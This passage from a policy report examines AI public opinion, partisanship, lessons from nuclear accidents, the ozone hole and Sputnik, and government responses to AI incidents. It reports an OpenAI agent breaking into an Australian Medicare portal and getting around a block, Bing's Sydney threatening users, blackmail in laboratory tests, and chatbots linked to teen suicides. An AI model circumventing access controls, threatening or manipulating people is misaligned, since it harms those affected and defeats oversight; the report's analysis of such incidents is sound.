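The summer's events may have affected this ranking more than they affected people's views of AI. Navigator Research found in October that more Americans wanted the president and Congress to make AI a priority, though it still ranked behind inflation and the economy. In Quinnipiac's September poll, nearly three-quarters of voters said they would be more likely to support a candidate who favoured stricter guardrails for AI, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). But that question considers AI in isolation, while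 on a real ballot the same candidate also has a party and a position on taxes.

Voters also need to see a difference between the parties before they can reward one of them. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. The Democrats had not gained much from disapproval of President Trump's handling of AI, which stood at 67% according to Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

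### Data centres, the midterms and campaign money

Opposition to data centres rose sharply in 2026. Annenberg found that the share of adults who opposed new ones in their area rose from 49% in late winter to 61% in early summer, far more than chance would explain. The increase was 15 points among Republicans and 12 among Democrats. In Quinnipiac's polls, opposition rose from 65% in March to nearly three-quarters in September. In March, opponents mainly cited electricity costs, water use and noise.

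Annenberg conducted almost all of its interviews before anyone outside the companies knew about the Hugging Face incident, so news of rogue agents can't have caused the rise it found in opposition to local data centers. The same survey found no significant change in what people expected AI to do to the country over the next ten years, which suggests that people can turn against a nearby data center without changing their minds about AI.

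Officials have responded more readily to concern about data centres than to concern about superintelligence. In Connecticut and New York, WSHU reports, leaders have approved moratoriums on data centres or spoken out against building them. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, pointed out that towns can already use planning and zoning law to refuse a data centre. A resident who objects to one knows which official to blame, and that official can refuse it, but someone worried about superintelligence has neither advantage.

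Data centres were an issue in major races before the midterm elections of November 3, which the Democrats won. In *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, do Rosario (2026) expects the new Congress to scrutinise technology companies more closely and to try again to pass safety rules. The win doesn't show that voters chose the Democrats because of AI, since the president's party usually loses seats in midterms and the AP-NORC poll had found the two parties almost level on the issue five weeks earlier. AI may have decided some local contests where a data centre was at issue, but the national result is poor evidence of a mandate to regulate frontier models.

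Frontier AI developers, or people who run them, have funded both sides of the political debate over regulation. By March, Birnbaum reports, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had put tens of millions of dollars into electing candidates friendly to AI and lobbying for light regulation. Both back Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state rules. Public First Action, which has received money from Anthropic, supports candidates who want safeguards.

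It is hard to tell from election results whether the money worked, because donors like to back candidates who were going to win anyway. The money may matter most between elections. Political scientists have long argued that when an issue is complicated and few voters follow it closely, officials and industry settle it among themselves. AI was such an issue for years. If the alarm of 2026 made more voters pay attention, it could weaken the donors' influence even if it changed no one's opinion of AI.

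### Does public attention lead attention in Congress?

In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) tested whether lawmakers take up AI after the public does. He collected about 4.9 million tweets about AI that the public posted from 2017 to 2019, along with 1,477 from members of Congress and 5,773 New York Times articles. He then sorted them by whether they framed AI as a source of economic innovation, an ethical and social problem, or a contest with other countries.

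To see who led whom, Schiff used *vector autoregression*, a method that predicts each series from its own past and from the past of the others. In a simplified form with two series, the equation for Congress is:

C(t) = a + b₁C(t−1) + … + bₖC(t−k) + d₁P(t−1) + … + dₖP(t−k) + error

Here C(t) is how much Congress talks about AI in period t, P is how much the public talks about it, and k is the number of earlier periods the model includes. If Congress is already talking about AI, it will probably continue, and the b terms account for this. If the d terms still improve the prediction, public attention tends to come before congressional attention. A matching equation for P tests whether Congress leads the public.

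Schiff found that public attention to AI predicted attention in Congress, and that this was the strongest link among the public, the press and lawmakers. This is a little surprising, since he cites an earlier study of 100 policy topics in which the general public did not lead Congress. The effect appeared only when people discussed AI in general or as an economic matter, not when they discussed its ethical and social implications.

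By Schiff's counts, lawmakers were already using the ethical frame in about 28% of their messages about AI, compared with 5% of the public's. They seem to have got the subject from somewhere other than Twitter, and experts and campaign groups are the likely candidates.

Schiff warns that his methods can only suggest causation. If an AI agent breaks into a company on Monday, the public reacts on Tuesday, and members of Congress react on Thursday after their staff brief them, public attention will predict congressional attention even if no member has read any public messages. Something similar happened in July 2026, when two House members unveiled a shutdown bill one day after OpenAI's disclosure, before pollsters had time to survey the public.

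Comparing news coverage with the number of AI laws also gives weak evidence, because both have grown since the release of ChatGPT and would correlate whether or not one drives the other. Coverage may prompt a bill, but a bill also generates coverage. A more convincing test would find something that raised public concern in some places and not in others, such as a proposed data centre, and compare how legislators from the two groups of places voted.

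Lawmakers can also talk about AI without legislating. Schiff measured messages, and his data end three years before ChatGPT. In early October 2026, after a summer of frequent talk about AI, members of Congress had still not agreed on any law limiting the technology. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 54% of voters said Congress was not taking the risks seriously enough. State legislatures have gone further, and their experience suggests one reason broad public agreement can fail to produce a law.

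### How AI became a partisan issue

AI was not a partisan issue when state legislatures began to regulate it. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and got answers from 129 offices in 44 states. They also studied four debates over AI regulations that passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois between 2019 and 2022. The answers and the debates both showed bipartisan support, even for some kinds of regulation that might be expected to divide the parties.

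Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can turn a new issue partisan: how people define the problem, what remedy the bill proposes, who campaigns for it, and which established policy field it lands in. A bill about racial bias in policing, for example, attracts different allies from a bill about faulty software. Almost nobody objects to a study commission, but people who dislike regulation object to a new regulator. Early sponsors of AI bills could often choose the policy field, and they avoided fields where the parties were already fighting, a tactic that Jacobson and colleagues call *subsystem shopping*. They also relied on academics whom both parties would listen to.

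This became harder as AI became linked to issues on which each party already had a position. Lobbyists became better organised, and legislators moved from mild measures to stronger ones. An alarming event could speed up all three changes, because it draws in campaigners and makes people more willing to consider stronger measures.

The study is limited as a guide to why AI bills fail. Only about 2% of the legislators replied, and they may have been unusually interested in AI. The case studies cover only bills that passed, which are more likely to have had support in both parties. These cases can show how sponsors avoided partisan conflict over some bills, but without failed bills for comparison, they can't show that those tactics are why the bills passed.

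Polls from 2026 fit their account fairly well. In the AP-NORC survey, Democrats and Republicans gave similar importance to keeping AI under human control, but they split over competition with other countries and harm to the environment, both older partisan disputes. In the same survey, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, compared with 71% and 66% in YouGov's late May poll. The two polls used different methods, so the gap may not really have widened. But Trump rejected new limits on AI in September, and some Republicans may have taken their view from him. If so, politicians were influencing public opinion, the reverse of what this section's question assumes.

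According to do Rosario, some lawmakers are now discussing a Senate committee devoted to AI. A safety bill would then no longer have to pass through a committee whose members already disagree about something else. The new committee would also let lobbyists on both sides concentrate their money in one place.

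## What did earlier technological disasters change?

People discussing how governments might respond to a frightening AI event often cite five earlier episodes: the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, the discovery of the ozone hole, and the Soviet launch of Sputnik. The responses included an industry body that inspects its own members, two treaties, the closure of a country's reactors, the near-elimination of a family of chemicals, and a spending race. The number of deaths doesn't explain these differences, since Sputnik killed nobody and Three Mile Island did no measurable harm.

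### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a cooling fault and several operator errors led to the partial meltdown of a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. About 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a nuclear accident and its cover-up, had opened 12 days earlier. American support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, according to *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (Bhardwaj, 2026).

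President Carter appointed a commission to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. It recommended strict government standards and told the industry to set and enforce its own standards as well. The U.S. House and Senate committees that oversaw nuclear safety held their first joint hearing to discuss the commission's report. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), then tightened its rules on operator training and emergency planning. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes a period of stricter enforcement that lasted until a Republican Congress attacked it in the 1990s.

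AI Impacts points out that before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, utilities in the United States had already cancelled many planned nuclear plants, and safety regulation was already getting stricter. The accident reinforced both trends. People often blame it for the decline of nuclear power in the country, where no new plant began construction for decades.

The more unusual result was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the nuclear operators founded in December 1979, two months after Carter's commission reported. About thirty years later, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. By then 26 companies ran 104 American reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected every site every two years. Each team of about 20 people spent two weeks at the site and several more weeks preparing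 and reviewing the results. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection.

INPO's power came mostly from its grades. Once a year, its president gathered the chief executives privately and showed them every site's grade, from 1 (the best) to 5. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it to the others at the meeting, and a 5 meant shutting the plant down. Plants with good grades paid less for insurance, and a company that left INPO risked losing its insurance. But INPO took years to gain authority. Its inspectors began reporting serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in 1984, including employees asleep at work. INPO did not help force out the company's leaders until 1988, after the plant had shut down.

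Nuclear plant operators accepted self-regulation because an accident at one plant could turn the public against every plant. They also began to share safety lessons and lend staff to whichever company was doing badly. *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's in-depth study of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), calls the success of this self-regulation surprising.

But INPO always worked alongside a government regulator. It reported serious problems at particular plants to the NRC, and no operator could run a reactor without the government's permission. The oil spill commission contrasts this with a voluntary programme, begun by the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2004, that let large investment banks assess their own risks. After banks such as Bear Stearns misjudged the housing market, the agency's chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed".

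We can't tell how much safer the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) made American reactors, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its own rules in the same years. In the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), David Victor, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, who sits on INPO's advisory board, credits INPO with improving both safety and economic performance.

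### Chernobyl and Fukushima

On April 26, 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded and burned, spreading radioactive material across Europe. AI Impacts reports that about 30 people died within three months. The World Health Organization estimates about 9,000 further deaths from cancer, a figure that other researchers dispute. The Soviet government did not admit the accident until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later.

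By September, governments on both sides of the Cold War had agreed on two binding treaties. One requires a country to warn others quickly about a nuclear accident that could affect them, and the other arranges emergency help. They could move so fast because the Soviet Union already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), both sides trusted the agency's experts, and the agency had published non-binding guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. The treaties were also narrow. They didn't limit reactor construction or set design standards.

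Individual countries imposed stronger restrictions. Italy closed all its nuclear plants after Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum, and the Soviet Union slowed construction. The world's nuclear operators founded an international association modelled on INPO, through which operators from rival blocs began to inspect each other's plants.

The 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan had the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, but no new treaty followed. On March 11, an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power that cooled the plant's reactors, and several melted down. Members of the International Atomic Energy Agency agreed only on a non-binding action plan. Most of the harm was in Japan, and treaties on warning and assistance already existed.

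Germany reacted more strongly than most countries. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) reports that about 250,000 people protested in the weeks after the accident. Angela Merkel's government had recently agreed to keep the newest reactors running into the 2030s. It suspended that plan almost at once, took eight older reactors offline, and decided by May to close all 17 by 2022. An earlier government had negotiated a version of this phase-out about a decade before, so here too the remedy existed before the accident.

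Germany's nuclear phase-out shifted profits between electricity producers. Jarvis and colleagues estimate that the annual operating profits of nuclear plants fell by 35%, while those of hard-coal plants rose by 64%. The four companies that owned the nuclear plants opposed the policy, but they also owned many coal and gas plants, which offset part of the loss. Companies that would gain from a restriction on AI, or that have other products to sell, may likewise resist it less than expected.

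### The ozone hole

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Producers lobbied against limits for a decade. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica had thinned sharply. This "hole" made the danger easy to picture, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to cutting CFCs. They later strengthened it and have now eliminated about 98% of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990.

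Governments adopted the Vienna Convention, the framework treaty for the Montreal Protocol, in March 1985, two months before the paper announcing the ozone hole came out. AI Impacts lists the convention among the discovery's results, but the hole was discovered during a negotiation that was already under way, and sped it up. Governments also signed the protocol shortly before scientists announced the best evidence of the hole's cause, aircraft measurements that tied it to CFCs.

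DuPont, the largest CFC producer, came to support limits partly because it expected to sell substitutes. The protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which made it harder to profit from refusing to join, and a fund later helped poorer countries comply. A company that gave up CFCs therefore had less reason to fear losing customers to a less careful rival.

### Sputnik

The Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite into orbit on October 4, 1957. An American rear admiral dismissed it as "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch", but much of the public was frightened, because a country that could launch a satellite might also be able to launch a nuclear warhead at the United States. The Soviet test of a long-range missile that August had caused much less alarm.

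Within a year of the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957, Congress passed a large education act and created the space agency NASA. The budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, tripled by 1959. The idea of generous federal funding for research was older than Sputnik. The engineer Vannevar Bush had called for it in 1945 and suggested $33.5 million for the foundation, but Congress gave it only $3.5 million in its first full year.

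Unlike the nuclear accidents, which were failures of technology, Sputnik caused alarm because a rival had succeeded. Americans concluded that the danger was falling behind. The rivals did later cooperate, but the treaty that banned nuclear weapons in orbit came ten years after Sputnik. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and cheap AI model in January 2025, some commentators called it another "Sputnik moment".

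### Five conditions for an agreement

Comparisons of such cases suggest that a shock is more likely to produce an international agreement when an institution that can draft one already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, the politics of the main countries are aligned, and a solution is ready. These conditions overlap with the four factors that Wilkinson and colleagues drew from other crises.

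| Event | Existing institution | Clear attribution | Harm across borders | Aligned politics | Ready solution | Binding agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
| Chernobyl | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in about five months |
| Fukushima | Yes | Yes | Slight | No | Partly | No |
| Ozone hole | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in about two years |
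| Sputnik | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |

Three Mile Island and Fukushima both involved an existing institution and a clear cause, so those conditions were evidently not enough. Harm across borders fits the results better, but it and aligned politics were present or absent together in these cases, so we can't separate their effects. Explaining the results by aligned politics is also nearly circular, because we know governments' interests were aligned after Chernobyl largely from their signing the treaties.

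Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and five cases can cover at most five of those combinations. The cases are also famous partly because of what followed them, and anyone filling in the table already knows the results. They are not independent either. The IAEA's guidelines grew out of concern after Three Mile Island, and Jarvis and colleagues describe Chernobyl as a focal point in German nuclear politics long before Fukushima.

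Adding other cases weakens the pattern. The COVID-19 pandemic harmed every country, and the World Health Organization already existed, but its members did not adopt a pandemic treaty until 2025, and the United States did not join. Whether a technology caused the alarming event may not matter much for national restrictions either. AI Impacts notes that opposition to genetically modified food rose sharply in many European countries between 1996 and 1999, after mad cow disease reached humans and scientists cloned Dolly the sheep. Neither event involved genetically modified crops, but the European Union ended up with a de facto moratorium on them.

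Chernobyl showed that rival powers can agree quickly on binding rules, and Fukushima showed that a severe accident doesn't always lead to a treaty. The ozone hole showed that a treaty doesn't require a mass-casualty disaster. But five cases are too few to estimate how likely an AI event would be to lead to an agreement, or to identify which missing condition would be most worth putting in place beforehand.

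The AI incidents of summer 2026 clearly met only one of the five conditions, attribution, and establishing it took an investigation. The harm barely crossed borders. But a duty to warn other countries promptly, like the one in the first Chernobyl treaty, would address delays such as OpenAI's month-long wait before telling Australia about the health portal. Governments wouldn't have to agree on how dangerous AI is to adopt such a duty.

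### What it cost to close reactors

Restricting a technology can do harm too, and economists have measured this most carefully for nuclear power after Fukushima. Jarvis and colleagues studied the ten German reactors that closed between 2011 and 2017. They trained a machine learning model on hourly data from the electricity system to estimate how much each power plant would have produced with and without the closures. They used the resulting increase in coal and gas burning to estimate the additional pollution and the deaths it caused.

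On average, nuclear output was 53 terawatt-hours a year lower than it would have been. Hard coal filled more than half of the gap, and gas and imports filled most of the rest. The 2020 working paper estimates that the additional air pollution killed more than 1,100 people a year. It puts the total cost at about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from these deaths. It puts the benefit from lower accident risk and less nuclear waste at only $0.2 billion a year.

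The cost estimate depends heavily on the method. Using a lower value for each life lost cuts the total to $6.4 billion. In the version published in 2022, Jarvis and his colleagues put the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, so the $12 billion figure is outdated.

The closures could be worth their cost if they prevented a disaster. The working paper calculates how likely the disaster would have to be. A cost of $12 billion a year over 21 years comes to about $250 billion, and a high estimate of the cost of Fukushima is $750 billion. The break-even probability is therefore:

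$250 billion ÷ $750 billion ≈ 0.33

For the closures to pay off, the chance of a Fukushima-sized accident in Germany over those 21 years would have to be one in three, or roughly one in ten using the lowest published cost of the closures. Research that Jarvis and colleagues cite puts the chance of such an accident anywhere in the world at 50% over 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors, so its chance of an accident over 21 years would be about 1% or less. That estimate rests on few accidents, but the true chance would have to be at least ten times higher for the closures to pay off.

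Some critics think this is the wrong comparison. Mark Delucchi of the University of California, Berkeley, said in Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power* that everyone already knew coal was probably worse than nuclear power, and that the important question was how much nuclear energy the world should have in the long term. New wind and solar power more than replaced the lost nuclear output, as Germany's defenders can point out, but it could have replaced coal if the reactors had kept running. When Jarvis and colleagues accounted for the possibility that the phase-out itself encouraged investment in renewables, their estimate fell from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion.

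Other estimates of the German death toll vary widely. In the preprint *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the reactors had stayed open, fossil fuels would have supplied 27% of German electricity in 2023 instead of 47%, and 5,800 deaths would have been avoided. WePlanet, a group that campaigns for nuclear power, gives 19,200. Much of its higher total comes from assuming that every reactor would have run until March 2026, for a total of 1,100 terawatt-hours of lost output. That works out at about 17 deaths per terawatt-hour, slightly fewer than the 21 implied by the 2020 working paper. The disagreement is therefore more about how long the reactors would have stayed open and what would have replaced them than about how deadly coal is.

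Japan halted all its reactors within 14 months of the 2011 Fukushima accident and imported more fossil fuel to replace them. In *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) found that electricity prices rose by up to 38%, mostly with larger increases in regions that had relied more on nuclear power. They used these regional differences to estimate that higher prices led people to use less heating and caused at least 1,280 additional deaths during very cold weather in 21 large cities between 2011 and 2014. If the effect was the same in the rest of the country, the total exceeds 4,500.

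The 2021 paper compares this total with a projected 130 deaths from radiation. In a research brief on an earlier version, however, Neidell and colleagues also gave an estimate of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation. By these estimates, the accident and evacuation together killed slightly more people than the price rise did in the 21 cities. The 2019 abstract's claim that ending nuclear production killed more people than the accident depends on extrapolating from those cities to the whole country. The claim also does not establish how many people the evacuation saved.

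In *Energy Saving May Kill*, He and Tanaka (2023) give a much higher estimate, about 7,710 early deaths a year, mostly in hot weather. They studied the government's campaigns to save electricity, which set targets that varied by region and urged people to use fans instead of air conditioning. They found that higher prices explained only 10% to 30% of the fall in electricity use, which suggests that Neidell and colleagues missed most of the harm by looking only at prices. The campaigns concentrated on summer, which may be why Neidell and colleagues found deaths from cold but little effect from heat.

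If He and Tanaka are right, most of the deaths came from how Japan handled the power shortage. The government could have kept the reactors off and still told elderly people to use their air conditioners. Part of the shortage was also unavoidable, because the disaster had destroyed a plant that supplied Tokyo. Caution alone didn't cause these deaths, but they show that a government imposing a sudden restriction needs to plan for what people will do without the technology.

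### Where nuclear power is a poor guide to AI

INPO could inspect a nuclear plant every two years because reactors change slowly, but an AI developer may release several generations of models in that time. Nuclear inspectors also know many of the ways a reactor can fail. Nobody has a comparable list for AI systems more capable than today's, or an accident record from which to calculate a break-even probability like Germany's.

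The small number of frontier developers should make an industry body easier to set up. Victor recommends starting with a few large companies working in the United States and then expanding. But he warns that with delay, more firms could reach the frontier, in China and elsewhere. Unlike a nuclear plant, which a company can't secretly copy, an AI model can be run by anyone with suitable computers once its weights are public.

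AI companies also compete much more directly than nuclear utilities did. Most American utilities had local monopolies, so they lost little by telling each other about their mistakes. When the oil spill commission recommended INPO's model to oil companies, the Oil & Gas Journal objected that cooperation between competing firms raised antitrust concerns and could expose proprietary information. Both objections apply to AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are exploring a standards body, but their model is the self-regulator for American brokers and investment firms, not INPO, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

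Bhardwaj also calls AI companies hostages of one another, but in a different sense. Nuclear operators feared that a careless rival would have an accident and ruin the whole industry, so they had a reason to make that rival more careful. Bhardwaj argues that an AI company may instead feel compelled to follow a reckless rival so as not to fall behind. An accident at one AI company could even help its competitors, because customers can switch chatbots far more easily than households could switch power companies.

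INPO also had a strong regulator behind it. Victor thinks that fear of government intervention is one of the main reasons industries regulate themselves, and that the US government may no longer be able to intervene credibly. He doubts that any AI incident so far is serious enough to produce a body like INPO. Three Mile Island led to INPO without causing measurable harm, but its operators needed a licence to stay in business.

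## Which AI failures have led to new rules?

Governments have responded to only some of the AI failures that have made news since 2023. Five well-known responses followed a leak of chat data, a car crash, teenage suicides, a flood of sexualised images and a break-in at a government website. In most of these cases, officials first used powers they already had, and new laws came much later or have not yet been passed. The table also includes two episodes that unsettled many people but led to no rule.

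| Event | Harm | Who acted | Time to first official action | Binding result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT data leak (March 2023) | Exposed chat titles and payment details | Italy's data protection authority | 10 days | Yes, a temporary order under existing law |
| Cruise robotaxi crash (October 2023) | One pedestrian seriously injured | California's Department of Motor Vehicles | 22 days | Yes, for one company |
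| Teenage suicides linked to chatbots (public from October 2024) | Deaths of several teenagers | Texas's attorney general, then California's legislature | About 7 weeks after the first lawsuit | Yes, a new state law after a year |
| Grok's sexualised images (from late December 2025) | Fake intimate images of real people, including children | India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Britain and others | About a week | Yes, mostly under existing law |
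| Medicare portal breach (June 2026) | Unauthorised access to files, but no patient records | Australia's government | 14 weeks, or 14 days after OpenAI reported it | Not yet |
| Bing's "Sydney" (February 2023) | Disturbing messages | Microsoft only | None | No |
| Blackmail in laboratory tests (2025) | None | AI developers only | None | No |

### Quick action under existing law

On March 20, 2023, a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' chat titles and payment information. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Data Protection Report (2023) describes the leak as the apparent trigger for the order. According to CR-online's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA*, the Garante also objected that OpenAI had no system for checking children's ages and no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge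 scale to train the model. The maximum penalty for ignoring the order was €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, according to Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* (2023).

OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy and restored it on April 28. Cyprus Mail (2023) reports that the company promised to make its privacy policy easier to see and to give people throughout the European Union a form for objecting to the use of their data in training. Italy's temporary order therefore led to changes across the EU in about four weeks.

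In late 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and told it to run a public information campaign, but a court in Rome annulled both penalties on March 18, 2026. Diritto.it's *OpenAI, annullata la sanzione del Garante privacy* explains that the Garante should have handed the case to Ireland's privacy authority. EU law gives one national authority the lead in privacy cases that cross borders, and the Irish authority took that role for OpenAI in February 2024, when it recognised the company's Irish subsidiary as OpenAI's EU base. The Garante issued its decision more than eight months later. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken privacy law.

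Governments moved even faster over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X found that Grok would edit photographs of real people to undress them or put them in bikinis. Some of the pictures showed children. On January 2, 2026, India's technology ministry gave X 72 hours to report what it was doing about the images. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok about a week later, and Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation under a 2023 online safety law. In mid-January, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing. Indonesia and Malaysia restored access within about three weeks of blocking it.

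Britain's Parliament had also voted in 2025 to make it a crime to create intimate images of someone without consent, but ministers did not bring the offence into force until February 2026. In the United States, President Trump had signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025, after a campaign by teenage girls whose classmates had made fake nude pictures of them. The act makes publishing such images a crime and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them once a victim asks.

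### What the Cruise crash did to two competitors

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi, which also hit her. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). According to Cruise, the taxi's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her.

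California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash. The *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date. In the suspension order, the DMV accused Cruise of failing to disclose, at a meeting the day after the crash, the manoeuvre that may have made the injuries worse. Cruise hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to investigate. The firm found that Cruise staff had intended to show regulators the whole video, but connection problems sometimes prevented this (Fortune, 2024). Nobody told the regulators in words that the car had dragged the woman. The DMV was therefore responding to Cruise's lack of candour as well as to the car's behaviour.

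The suspension applied only to Cruise. Two months earlier, California's utilities commission had allowed both Cruise and its main competitor, Waymo, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city opposed this, and the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) repeated a request that the commission reverse the expansion. A reversal would have restricted Waymo too. But Waymo kept its permission, and in March 2024 the commission let it expand into Los Angeles. By April 2025, Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week across several cities.

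Cruise paused its driverless service everywhere and its chief executive resigned, according to OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024). In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash and agreed to pay $500,000. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business the next month, after spending more than $10 billion on it, and moved what remained into its driver-assistance work.

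The crash may only have hastened GM's decision to give up on Cruise. GM lost $732 million on Cruise in the third quarter of 2023, which ended two days before the crash, according to The Robot Report. GM blamed its decision on the cost of expanding and growing competition, but the competition had grown partly because Waymo was carrying passengers while Cruise was off the road.

Waymo's position was the opposite of a nuclear operator's after Three Mile Island, when one company's accident threatened the whole industry. If a regulator penalises only the company at fault, each company has good reason to be safer and more candid than its competitors, but little reason to help them improve. These incentives also depend on customers telling the companies apart, as they apparently did in San Francisco.

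### Teenagers and companion chatbots

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Texas's attorney general opened an investigation in December, and in January 2025 California state senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots that Garcia campaigned for. In August, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his suicide. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025.

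SB 243 has been in force since January 2026. Companies that offer companion chatbots must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also tell users they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might be misled, and remind known minors every three hours to take a break. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue. On the day he signed the law, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from minors, because he thought it might amount to a ban.

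Speakers at a conference in Dublin largely agreed on why children's cases attract attention. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) quotes Gill Whitehead, a visiting fellow at Oxford, on society's "very low tolerance for harm to children". Andrew Strait of the UK's AI Security Institute warned that causation is hard to prove. Building a case about social media took whistleblowers and companies' internal studies, and conversations with a chatbot are even more private. The families who sued had unusual evidence because the chatbots' replies were saved word for word, but the transcripts can't show what the teenagers would have done without the chatbots.

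Penalties elsewhere have been small. In July 2026, Italy's Garante fined Character.AI's owner €158,000 for several faults, including weak safeguards for minors, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*.

### Australia's response to a minor breach

The Australian case did little harm but led to the most ambitious proposal of the five. On September 24, 2026, the government announced that an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance programme, in June. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes this as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. After the portal blocked the agent's access to some information, the agent found a way around the block and obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*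 quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the effect "relatively minor".

OpenAI's month-long delay in reporting the breach caused much of the anger. On September 10, it reported the breach by emailing an inbox that the agency running Medicare uses for security tips from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the government's response from documents tabled in parliament. Staff opened the email the next afternoon, confirmed the vulnerability on September 15, and took nine days in all to tell the prime minister's office. The government's own systems had missed the intrusion for almost three months.

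On November 10 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced plans for an AI safety regulator. It would enforce mandatory standards on every frontier developer that wants to operate in Australia, ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports. Companies would have to control security throughout development and use, manage serious risks, and quickly tell the government when a model behaves in ways its developers didn't intend. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review by its agencies, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). One recommendation was to consider a new "failure to prevent" crime for companies that take no reasonable steps to stop their models doing harm.

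None of this is law yet. LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website* reports that the government plans to introduce its bill in 2027. The government had been working on AI standards before it announced the breach. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* cites assistant minister Andrew Charlton, who said in September that a bill was due by the end of the year and that the breach had confirmed the government's priorities. So the breach probably strengthened the bill but didn't speed it up.

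Australia needed legislation partly because it is unclear whether the breach broke any existing law. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament in October that they would welcome a duty to report such breaches, and acknowledged that reporting was currently voluntary. They have some commercial reason to want the duty, because a company that reports voluntarily is embarrassed while a rival that keeps quiet may not be.

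### Alarming events that changed little

In February 2023, Microsoft gave some users access to a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. The chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened people who annoyed it, and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. The story was on front pages within days. Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges, which mostly ended the behaviour. No government made a rule in response.

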